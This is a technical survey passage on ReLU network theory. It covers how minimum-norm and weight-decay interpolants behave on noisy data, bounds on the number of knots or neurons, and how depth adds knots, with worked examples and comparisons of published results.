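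No method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times L/m. If every target is zero, the true function could be a tent of slope L in one of the gaps, pointing either up or down. Both tents fit the data, so any prediction at the peak is off by at least L/(2m) for one of them.

Hanin's bound is a real guarantee, but it is weak evidence that simplicity improves predictions. A rule that copies the target of the nearest training point errs by at most L·|x − x′|, half of Hanin's bound, even though its graph is a staircase. The bound also applies equally to all the tied interpolants, however many knots they have.

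The advantage over copying appears when the target is smooth. Suppose its second derivative is at most κ in size and the inputs are a distance d apart. Connecting the dots then has an error of at most κd²/8, and because of the triangles described earlier, every other minimiser lies within κd²/2 of the connect-the-dots function. With ten times as many data points, these bounds become a hundred times smaller, while the error from copying shrinks only tenfold.

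### Two close inputs with different targets

The step that bounded the slopes fails when the targets are noisy. If two inputs are very close and their targets differ by a random error, the segment between them can be arbitrarily steep, even when the true function is flat.

Suppose the true function is zero and the noisy data are (0, 0), (0.1, 1), (1.1, 1) and (1.2, 0). The segments have slopes 10, 0 and −10, so the curvature is negative at both interior points. The connect-the-dots interpolant stays at 1 across the wide gap in the middle. The interpolant with the fewest knots extends the two steep segments into the gap until they meet. Its only knot is at x = 0.6, where it reaches 1 + 10·0.5 = 6.

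Both functions have a total slope change of 20. Penalising the biases favours the spike, which has a penalty of 23.3 against 24.9 for connecting the dots. Penalising the slope changes raised to a power below 1 also favours the spike. So the two penalties that reliably selected the sparser function on the five points select the worse prediction here.

Moving the points of each close pair ten times closer together makes the spike much taller:

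| interpolant | highest value in the wide gap | mean absolute error there | mean squared error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| connect-the-dots | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one knot, close pairs 0.1 apart | 6 | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| one knot, close pairs 0.01 apart | 51 | 26 | 884 |

A tall spike needs a close pair of data points on each side of the gap. If the left pair is 0.01 apart and the right pair is 1 apart, the gentler line on the right limits the spike's height to 1.99. In general, the height is proportional to the length of the gap divided by the spacing of the wider pair.

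### When the error stays proportional to the noise

When a model interpolates noisy data, its error can behave in three ways as the dataset grows. In *benign* overfitting, the error approaches the best possible error. In *tempered* overfitting, it stays above the best possible but within a constant factor of it. In *catastrophic* overfitting, it grows without limit. Mallinar and colleagues proposed this division and coined the term "tempered", though "benign overfitting" is older. They observed tempered overfitting in simulations with neural networks.

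Connecting the dots is an example of tempered overfitting, in which the error caused by noise neither vanishes nor grows without bound as data are added. Each prediction is a weighted average of two noisy targets, so more data make the zigzags narrower but not shorter. If the true function is flat and the noise has variance σ², the mean squared distance to that function between the first and last data points is ⅔σ², regardless of the number of points.

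In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2024) study the prediction error of the minimum-norm interpolant, where the norm penalises the biases but not the skip connection. They assume that the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and that the true function is Lipschitz. They measure error by the average of |f(x) − y|^p, which is the mean absolute error for p = 1 and the mean squared error for p = 2.

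The distribution of gaps between inputs explains this result. Among n random inputs, a given gap is shorter than 1/H times the average with probability about 1/H. A spike of height H needs two such gaps, one on each side, which happens with probability about 1/H². The average of H^p over all gaps is therefore finite only if p is below 2, and it grows like 1/(2 − p) as p approaches 2. At p = 2, the tallest of n spikes is about √n high, and the average squared height grows like log n. By this estimate, the squared error diverges slowly, roughly doubling as n grows from a thousand to a million.

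Joshi and colleagues prove the corresponding statements:

| measure of error | connect-the-dots, random inputs | minimum norm, random inputs | minimum norm, evenly spaced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| power p from 1 to below 2, typical training set | proportional to the noise | proportional to the noise, with a factor of order 1/(2 − p) | proportional to the noise |
| power p of 2 or more, typical training set | proportional to the noise | diverges | proportional to the noise |
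| average over all training sets | finite | infinite for every p | finite |

"Typical" means with probability approaching 1 as the dataset grows. The upper limits hold for any noise distribution, and the divergence holds for Gaussian noise when the true function is zero. With evenly spaced inputs, no two points are unusually close, and a spike can at most double the height the function would otherwise reach. The divergence therefore needs both noisy targets and uneven inputs.

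The last row of the table comes from the ends of the data. The minimum-norm interpolant continues its first segment to the left of the first input, and this line is steep if the first two inputs are close together. The chance that they are closer than ε times the average spacing is about ε, while the error grows like 1/ε, so the average error over training sets is infinite even though the error for a typical training set is moderate. The connect-the-dots function in the table is constant beyond the outermost points. If it continues along its outer segments instead, as in the five-point example, its average error is also infinite.

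When the penalty leaves out the biases, the function that connects the data points with straight lines has the same penalty as the spiky function. The upper bounds apply to every minimiser, but whether the squared error diverges depends on which one training returns. A network trained with weight decay on the weights alone could therefore show either tempered or catastrophic overfitting, with the same penalty in both cases.

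None of these interpolants is benign, and a different kind of smoothness may not help. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) measures a function's size by a norm built from the p-th powers of its values and derivatives. It shows that every interpolant whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest has an excess error on noisy data that does not shrink to zero as the number of data points, n, grows. Around a mislabelled point that is not too close to its neighbours, such an interpolant can't return quickly to the true function, so it stays wrong over a stretch about as long as a typical gap between data points. There are on the order of n such stretches, each about 1/n long, so they cover a constant share of the inputs.

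In one dimension, however, their conditions allow only a penalty on the function and its first derivative, with p between 1 and 1.5. This rules out both total slope change and the integral that the cubic spline minimizes.

### Flipped labels

Spikes matter much less in classification, where being wrong by 51 counts the same as being wrong by 1. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir study this case in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*. The inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the true label is +1 everywhere, and each training label is flipped to −1 with probability p < 1/2. The network matches every training label, including the flipped ones. Its *clean error* is the fraction of new inputs on which it predicts −1.

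For large datasets, they prove that the clean error of every KKT point lies between a constant times p⁵ and a constant times √p. The lower limit comes from runs of five consecutive flipped labels, which start at a fraction p⁵ of the points. By a lemma of Safran and colleagues, the network must be negative throughout at least one gap in each run. The upper limit holds because the number of pieces in a KKT point is proportional to the number of label switches, which is about 2p(1 − p)m for m training points. The possible classifiers therefore have a VC dimension of order pm, and the gap between training and test error is at most of order √(pm/m) = √p.

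At p = 0.1 these limits are 0.00001 and 0.32, up to constants. For local minima of the norm, Kornowski and colleagues prove that the clean error is proportional to p. If a single flipped point lies between two points labelled +1, the function at a local minimum runs straight from −1 at the flipped point to +1 at the next one, so it is negative on half of that gap. Between two neighbouring points labelled +1, it stays positive.

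The constant can be worked out for the minimum-norm classifiers that Drabik and colleagues describe, under their conditions on the inputs. These functions pass through −1 and +1 at every switch and so cross zero exactly in the middle of the gap. They are wrong on the whole of a gap between two flipped points and on half of a gap at a switch. The expected clean error, ignoring the ends of the data, is

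p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p.

A rule that copies the nearest label has the same clean error. The error also doesn't depend on whether the classifier has one knot in each segment or many, because all the minimisers agree in sign at every point between the outermost switches.

Their results do not depend on the width, as long as the network is wide enough to fit the data. But gradient flow guarantees only a KKT point, which need not be a local minimum. The linear rate is therefore a reasonable conjecture for trained networks, and Kornowski and colleagues make it, but only the wider range has been proved.

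### When the limit on knots grows with the data

Shevchenko and colleagues' limit of three knots per gap grows with the dataset, and so does the limit Liang and colleagues prove on the number of distinct neuron directions, which is 2M − 1 for M points on a line. Connecting the dots fits any M targets, even pure noise, with at most M − 2 knots, so a limit of 2M − 1 directions excludes no set of targets and gives no guarantee about new inputs. Liang and colleagues make this objection to their own bound, and add that even a fixed number of pieces allows a large class of functions, as the tent of height 1,000 illustrates.

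The bound of Safran and colleagues avoids both difficulties because their target network keeps the number of switches fixed as the dataset grows, and only the sign of the output matters. If labels are flipped at random, the number of switches is no longer fixed. With 1,000 points and 10% flipped labels there are about 180 switches, so the limit of 32r + 67 pieces is about 5,800, far more than the number of points. The number of pieces per data point then no longer shrinks as the dataset grows, so the clean error levels off instead of vanishing.

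For regression, Liang and colleagues point to the slopes. Their theorem limits the slope of the learned function to

6 + (2/λ) · (mean of the squared targets)

for one input, where λ is the strength of weight decay. This limit doesn't grow with the dataset if the targets are bounded. Functions with bounded slopes have a small *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs at the training inputs. Standard results turn that into a bound on the gap between training error and error on new points.

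On an interval of length ℓ, with slopes of at most L and values within a range B, the complexity is of order √(LℓB/n). For the five points at λ = 0.01, L = 766, ℓ = 4 and B = 3. The bound is valid but loose, because with similar targets it would take about 900,000 points to bring this quantity down to 0.1, ignoring constants.

The bound also depends on λ staying positive. As λ goes to zero, the permitted slope grows like 1/λ, so the bound no longer excludes the spikes that appear in the minimum-norm interpolant. With a fixed λ, the network cannot fit noisy targets exactly once the data are dense, because the slopes needed for an exact fit grow with n.

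### What inductive bias explains

The trouble comes from fitting the data exactly, since the same measure of simplicity works well when the network is allowed to miss its targets. Joshi and colleagues note that a network trained to balance the norm against the training error approaches the true function under mild assumptions. Large step sizes, which prevent exact fits to noisy data, have a similar effect without any penalty on the norm. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* points out that much practical training stops long before the network fits noisy labels. Theorems about interpolants may therefore describe a stage that such networks never reach.

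Even without noise, a bias towards simple functions helps only if the true function is simple at the scale of the data. Samples of sin(πx) at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all zero, so the interpolant with the least total slope change is the zero function. It has no knots and fits the samples exactly, but its error halfway between them is 1.

It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from training. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network that nobody trains at all. They pick its parameters uniformly at random from all bounded settings that fit the data to within a tolerance τ. If some smaller network, w neurons wide and d layers deep, explains the data, then the probability of missing a new target by more than τ is at most of order

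w · d · W · D / n

up to logarithms, where W and D are the width and depth of the large network. The large network can contain a copy of the small one in a huge number of ways, so settings that behave like it fill most of the available volume. With a fraction q of corrupted labels, and a depth that grows with the dataset, the error is of order Wq, which is again tempered.

This could mean that the simplicity people credit to gradient descent comes from the architecture, but the theorem doesn't settle this for the networks discussed here. A network with one input, one hidden layer and W neurons has only about 3W parameters, and a bound proportional to w·W/n is no better than one obtained by counting parameters. With 1,000 neurons, the result for corrupted labels is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

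## What holds with several inputs or more layers

With two inputs u and v, a neuron computes a·max(0, w₁u + w₂v + b), and its knot becomes the line w₁u + w₂v + b = 0. With d inputs, the knot becomes a *hyperplane*, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The network's function is affine (a tilted plane, for two inputs) on each region between the hyperplanes. There can be many more regions than neurons. For example, 100 lines can cut the plane into 5,051 regions, while 100 knots cut a line into only 101 pieces.

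### How many hyperplanes noisy training leaves

Liang and colleagues extend the limit of three knots per gap, which applies when training adds Gaussian noise to its updates, to any number of inputs. In the same limit of large width and vanishing noise, with weight decay on all parameters, the vectors (w, b) line up along at most 2P − 1 directions. P is the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the data points into two groups, including the case where all fall on the same side. Each direction fixes a hyperplane and its active side, so the trained network is equivalent to one with at most 2P − 1 neurons.

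For M data points in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line, a classical formula by Cover gives

P = C(M−1, 0) + C(M−1, 1) + … + C(M−1, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. Ten points in the plane give P = 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, and the bound is 91. The bound grows quickly with the number of inputs:

| data points | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
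|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 91 | 259 | 763 | 1,023 |
| 100 | 199 | 9,901 | 323,599 | 151 million | 35 trillion |

For 100 points in the plane, the bound already exceeds the width of a 1,000-neuron network, so it places no restriction on that network. The bound is lower when the points are in special positions. For example, it is 19 for ten points on one line, regardless of the number of inputs.

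The proof groups the possible vectors z = (w, b) into *cells*, each containing the vectors that activate the same data points. Once a neuron's output weight takes its best value, the neuron's effect on the training objective is proportional to

|z|² − (q·z)²,

where q is a sum over the active points that depends on the current errors and on the strength of weight decay. The term |z|² is the cost of weight decay, and (q·z)² is the gain from a better fit. At the end of training, the gain cannot exceed the cost anywhere, because a neuron there could grow and keep lowering the objective. Neurons of nonzero size survive only where the two are equal. In each cell, this happens in at most one direction inside the cell or at most two on its boundary, which neighbouring cells share. There are 2P cells, and in one of them no data point is active, so neurons there gain nothing and decay to zero.

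Some of the theorem's limitations also apply to the one-input version. Nobody has proved that the function approaches a single limit as the noise vanishes, so the theorem describes every limit that can be reached along some sequence of noise levels falling to zero. The statement about directions also assumes that the distribution of neurons converges in a fairly strong sense. The theorem requires weight decay to stay above zero, whereas Shevchenko and colleagues' result on the shape of the function also covers weight decay that shrinks to zero.

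### Which neurons can coexist

Each learned neuron has a pattern that marks every data point + if the neuron is active there, − if inactive, and 0 if the neuron's hyperplane passes through the point. Two patterns are comparable if changing some marks of one to 0 produces the other. Liang and colleagues prove that no two learned neurons have comparable patterns, that every learned neuron is active on at least one data point, and that at most two learned patterns can come from the same pattern of + and − marks by changing marks to 0.

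With three points, neurons with the patterns (+, +, −) and (+, 0, −) cannot both survive, because changing one mark turns the first pattern into the second. Neurons with the patterns (+, 0, −) and (+, +, 0) can occur together, but a third with the pattern (0, +, −) cannot join them, because all three patterns come from changing one mark of (+, +, −) to 0.

With one input, these rules reproduce the limit of three knots per gap. If a right-active neuron has its knot inside the gap, no right-active neuron can have a knot at either end, but left-active neurons still can. The rules also allow at most two knots in total at or beyond the outermost data points, and if there are two, they lie exactly on those points.

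### Bounds for minimum-norm solutions

When the norm includes the biases, the same cells limit the number of neurons in the exact fits with the smallest norm. Inside a cell, one neuron can replace several without changing any output on the data, and this lowers the norm, just as merging two knots in one gap did. De Dios and Bruna conclude that every such fit has at most one neuron per cell, or at most 92 neurons for ten points in the plane. They also show that all these fits use the same direction in any cell they share, so they can differ only in how much each neuron contributes. The result fails if the norm leaves out the biases, as we would expect from the one-input case.

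Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, prove the same kind of sparsity with a piecewise linear certificate, similar to the one used earlier to locate knots on the line. Their count, which includes hyperplanes that pass through data points, is 180 for the ten points.

| result for ten points in the plane | applies to | most neurons |
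|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | noisy training with weight decay, as noise vanishes | 91 |
| de Dios and Bruna | every minimum-norm interpolant | 92 |
| Del Grande and colleagues | every minimum-norm interpolant | 180 |
| de Dios and Bruna, citing older work | at least one minimum-norm interpolant | 10 |
| Nakhleh and Nowak | every minimiser with a power p below 1 | 10 |

The bounds of 91 and 92 describe different things, and this matters more than the gap of one between them because no general theorem shows that training reaches a minimum-norm interpolant. The last two rows suggest that the larger bounds are far above what the data require.

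Del Grande and colleagues also show that, with a small amount of weight decay and label noise, the penalised solution has as many neurons as the minimum-norm interpolant, under conditions that make this interpolant unique and its certificate well behaved. If no neuron's hyperplane passes through a data point, and some further independence conditions hold, the neurons' parameters move by an amount proportional to the strength of the penalty.

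### A bend that stops halfway

One-input networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many knots. This fails with two inputs, and Liang and colleagues give max(0, u, v) as a counterexample. Its graph bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin. A neuron bends by the same amount along its entire line, so a finite sum of neurons cannot produce a bend that stops at the origin.

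A second hidden layer removes the problem, because

max(0, u, v) = max(0, v + max(0, u − v)).

The first layer computes max(0, u − v), max(0, v) and max(0, −v), and a single neuron in the second layer combines them.

### Large steps stop protecting against noise

With a large step size, gradient descent can settle only on functions whose slope changes are limited, but the limit is weak near the edge of the data. With one input, the edge is just two short stretches, whereas with many inputs it contains most of the volume. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* works this out for data spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If a neuron's hyperplane lies at distance t from the centre, its slope change counts towards the limit with a weight of order (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.5, this factor is 1/8 with one input and 1/4,096 with ten.

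A neuron can therefore satisfy the limit and keep large weights if it is active on few data points. The ball has exponentially many separate caps near its surface where neurons can do this. The paper calls this *neural shattering*, because the hyperplanes break the dataset into small pieces.

With large steps, the gap between training error and error on new points still shrinks as the number of data points n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where d is the number of inputs. For solutions that minimise the weight-decay objective, the gap shrinks at about n^(−1/4) or faster, whatever d is. Large steps have therefore been proved worse only for eight or more inputs. With ten inputs, cutting the gap tenfold can take more than 300,000 times as much data with large steps, compared with about 10,000 times as much with weight decay.

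Even with one input, the guarantee is weaker if the error includes the ends of the data. Over the whole range, the squared error of a well-fitted stable solution is at most of order n^(−4/11), and no method can guarantee better than n^(−1/2) for this class of functions. In the interior alone, the rate is n^(−4/5).

In one experiment, a network of 2,048 neurons was trained on 512 samples of a linear function of ten inputs, with noise of variance 1. With step size 0.9 and no weight decay, each neuron was active on at most 10% of the data after training, and the mean squared error was 1.105. With step size 0.01 and weight decay 0.1, all neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055. The paper calls these training errors, but its conclusion that the first network overfitted makes sense only if they measure distance from the true function. In that case, predicting zero everywhere would give an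 error of 0.083, so the first network did much worse than a constant and the second only slightly better. The two runs also differ in step size, so they don't isolate the effect of weight decay.

### Nearly linear fits in very many dimensions

When there are far more inputs than data points, hyperplanes may hardly matter. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, train one or two neurons without biases, and with output weights fixed at ±1, on random data whose points are almost at right angles to one another.

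The set of data points that activate each neuron soon stops changing, and from then on training is close to ordinary linear regression on that set. A single neuron with output weight +1 cannot produce negative outputs, so it fits the positive targets and outputs zero on the others. The final weights lie close to the minimum-norm solution, which is also a linear fit of a subset of the data. For n points with d independent inputs of equal variance, the distance between the two solutions is bounded above and below by constant multiples of √(n/d), so they are not identical.

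The theorem requires d to be at least a large constant times n², which means well over 10,000 inputs for 100 data points. Lai and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on a single neuron, in which three badly placed points in three dimensions ruled out any such general description. We can conclude little about wide networks from their result, because many neurons with different active sets could share the fitting.

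### A second layer creates knots

In a network with one input and two hidden layers, each neuron in the second layer computes max(0, g(x)), where g is a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs plus a bias. The function g is piecewise linear, so max(0, g) has a new knot wherever g crosses zero. It also keeps the knots of g where g is positive, but not where g is negative.

Suppose the first layer computes the connect-the-dots interpolant f of the five points, and a second-layer neuron computes max(0, f(x) − 2). Since f crosses the value 2 at x = 2.5, the neuron's output has a new knot there. The knots at 1 and 2 disappear, and the knot at 3 stays. No first-layer neuron has its knot at 2.5, so computing −b/w for every neuron no longer gives all the knots. Plonka and colleagues give a recursive algorithm that converts the parameters of a deeper network into a list of knots.

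If the first layer has N neurons, g has up to N + 1 straight pieces, and each can cross zero once. Two hidden layers of ten neurons can have up to 10 + 10·11 = 120 knots, 10 from the first layer and 11 from each neuron in the second. Plonka and colleagues show that networks with up to three hidden layers can place as many knots at will as they have parameters, not counting the output layer's parameters or the freedom to rescale neurons. That makes 110 knots for two layers of ten. The network has too few parameters for the slope changes at those knots to all be chosen freely as well.

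Greater depth can make the number of knots exponential. Two neurons can compute

2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output into another copy doubles the number of pieces, since each half of the tent covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Ten copies use 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces. A small change to the first copy moves nearly all the knots, though, so they are far from independent.

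Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, determines how much accuracy depth can buy. For functions of one input whose slope changes at a bounded rate, a network of width N and depth L can reach an error of order

(N²L² · log N)^(−2),

and no network of that size can do better in the worst case if its parameters stay bounded. Doubling both width and depth quadruples the number of neurons and cuts the error by a factor of about 256. Quadrupling the neurons in a single hidden layer cuts it by 16. Nagler's construction encodes information about the target function in the digits of the weights, and nothing suggests that gradient descent finds such networks.

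### Knots at mirror images of the data

The location of the extra knots in a network with minimal weight decay depends on its architecture. *A Library of Mirrors* considers networks made of many small parallel subnetworks with unpenalised biases, and again turns training into a Lasso problem with a finite list of features.

The clearest case uses the absolute value |z| in place of max(0, z). The first layer then computes a V centred at a data point x₁, and the second layer subtracts a threshold that places a knot at another data point x₂. The V is symmetric, so it crosses the threshold again at 2x₁ − x₂, the mirror image of x₂ about x₁. For data at 0, 1 and 4, reflecting 0 about 1 puts a knot at 2, inside the gap between 1 and 4. For the five evenly spaced points, every mirror image is a whole number, so none falls inside a gap. With a third hidden layer, reflections of reflections appear.

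ReLU subnetworks with one neuron per layer never produce reflections, at any depth. Each layer only preserves or reverses the order of its inputs, so the output can cross zero at most once. The features of these subnetworks are ramps and capped ramps (flat, then sloping, then flat) with knots at data points, and layers beyond the second hidden one add no new kinds of features. Reflections return when each subnetwork has two first-layer neurons, which together can form a V.

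In the experiments, networks trained with Adam and a penalty of 10⁻⁷ closely matched the Lasso solutions, including the knots at mirror images. There are only a few examples, though, and the plots don't show how often training failed to match. As with one hidden layer, the Lasso returns only some of the optimal networks, so other optimal networks may have knots elsewhere. The corresponding problem is still unsolved for standard fully connected networks, where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.
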